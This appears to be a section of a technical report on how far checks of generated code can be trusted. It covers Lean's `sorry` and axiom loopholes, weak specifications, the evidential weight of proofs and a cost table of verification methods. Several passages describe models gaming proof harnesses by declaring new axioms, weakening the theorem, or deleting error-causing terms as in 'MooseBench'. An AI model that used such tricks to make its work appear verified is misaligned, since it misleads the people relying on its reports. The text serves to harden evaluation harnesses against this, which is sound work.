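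An exit code of 0 from Python shows that Hoare's division program finished for x = 7 and y = 2. If Lean returns 0 for a complete proof of the program's specification, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y, for every x and every positive y.

An exit code of 0 means something very different in Python and Lean because omissions have opposite effects. A Python program returns 0 unless something stops it, so leaving out a check makes a 0 more likely, whereas Lean reports an error if a step needed for the proof is missing. Lean also normally requires a proof that a function terminates, so it rejects a direct translation of Hoare's loop that allows y = 0.

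There is one important exception. The keyword `sorry` stands for a proof that somebody still has to write:

```lean
def divide (x y : Nat) : Nat × Nat := (0, 0)

theorem divide_correct (x y : Nat) (h : 0 < y) :
    x = (divide x y).2 + y * (divide x y).1
      ∧ (divide x y).2 < y := by
  sorry
```

This is the broken division program from earlier, so the theorem is false. Lean still accepts the file. It warns that the declaration uses `sorry` but returns exit code 0, so a harness that checks only the exit code would record the theorem as proved.

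Turning warnings into errors fixes this for a single file, but a placeholder can also be in another file that the proof imports. The command `#print axioms divide_correct` is more reliable because it lists every unproved assumption behind the theorem, including those in imported files. An unfinished proof shows up as `sorryAx`. Many ordinary Lean proofs rely on up to three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A harness should reject any other axiom unless somebody has approved it, because a model can declare the statement it needs as a new axiom, and Lean accepts this without a warning.

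Lean files can also contain code that changes how Lean processes the rest of the file, so it is safer to recheck the compiled result of an untrusted file in a separate process, for example with lean4checker. The harness should also keep its own copy of the theorem. Otherwise, a model that can't prove the original statement could weaken it until the proof succeeds, much as the models in MooseBench deleted terms that caused errors.

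### Specifications that are too weak

Even a complete proof shows only that the program meets the written specification. If the specification for dividing x by y leaves out the condition that the remainder r is less than y, a program that sets the quotient q to 0 and r to x satisfies it, since x = x + y × 0. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

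Trying out a specification before proving anything can reveal such gaps. For x = 7 and y = 2, the weak version of the division specification accepts four answers:

| Quotient | Remainder | x = r + y × q | r < y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | True | False |
| 1 | 5 | True | False |
| 2 | 3 | True | False |
| 3 | 1 | True | True |

Only the last is right, so the specification needs the second condition. A programmer can check the specification by writing a few deliberately wrong programs and confirming that it excludes them, just as Yu and colleagues used wrong patches to strengthen tests.

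If a model writes the specification as well as the program, it can put the same misunderstanding into both. For example, a proof that a program solves −2u″ = 8 doesn't show that the program is correct for a rod with a conductivity of 1. A proof about real numbers also doesn't cover the rounding errors in a simulation that uses floating-point numbers. A proof about a LAMMPS script would first need a formal description of what each LAMMPS command does.

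A weak specification limits how much a proof can raise confidence, because wrong programs can meet it. Suppose 1 percent of wrong programs meet a specification, and a model finds proofs for 30 percent of the programs that meet it. Then 30 percent of correct programs and 0.3 percent of wrong ones get proofs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.003 = 100. That is far higher than any other check here achieved, but a more reliable proof checker wouldn't raise it.

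A failed attempt at a proof, by contrast, is weak evidence that the program is wrong. In this example, it lowers the probability that the program is correct from 50 to about 41 percent, because most correct programs also remain unproved. A simulator run with few false alarms gives stronger evidence when it fails than when it passes. The two checks therefore work well together, because a quick run can rule out broken programs before anyone spends time trying to prove them correct.

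### Cost, coverage and remaining risk

| Check | Cost | Coverage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | One run and no knowledge of the answer | Crashes and hangs on one input | Any mistake that doesn't stop the program |
| Tests from an independent source | Someone must choose inputs and know the outputs | Results on the chosen inputs | Untested behaviour; stronger tests rejected 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified |
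| Tests by the model that wrote the code | A few more requests to the model | The model's own reading of the request | The same misunderstanding in code and tests; 22 to 33% of passing patches failed independent tests |
| Agreement among generated programs | Several programs and many runs | Mistakes that differ between programs | Shared mistakes; about a third of tasks with errors showed no disagreement |
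| Comparison with a trusted program | A reference program, and someone to judge the differences | All inputs tried | Inputs not tried and faults in the reference; 27% of wrong Java patches passed |
| Comparison with an exact solution | A formula and one run | The quantities that the formula gives | Mistakes that cancel, and real problems that have no formula |
| Metamorphic relations | Knowledge of the subject and at least two runs | Results that are inconsistent with each other | Consistent results for the wrong problem |
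| Proof | A formal specification and often a long search for a proof | All permitted inputs | A weak or wrong specification, extra axioms, placeholders, and differences between the proved program and the one that runs |
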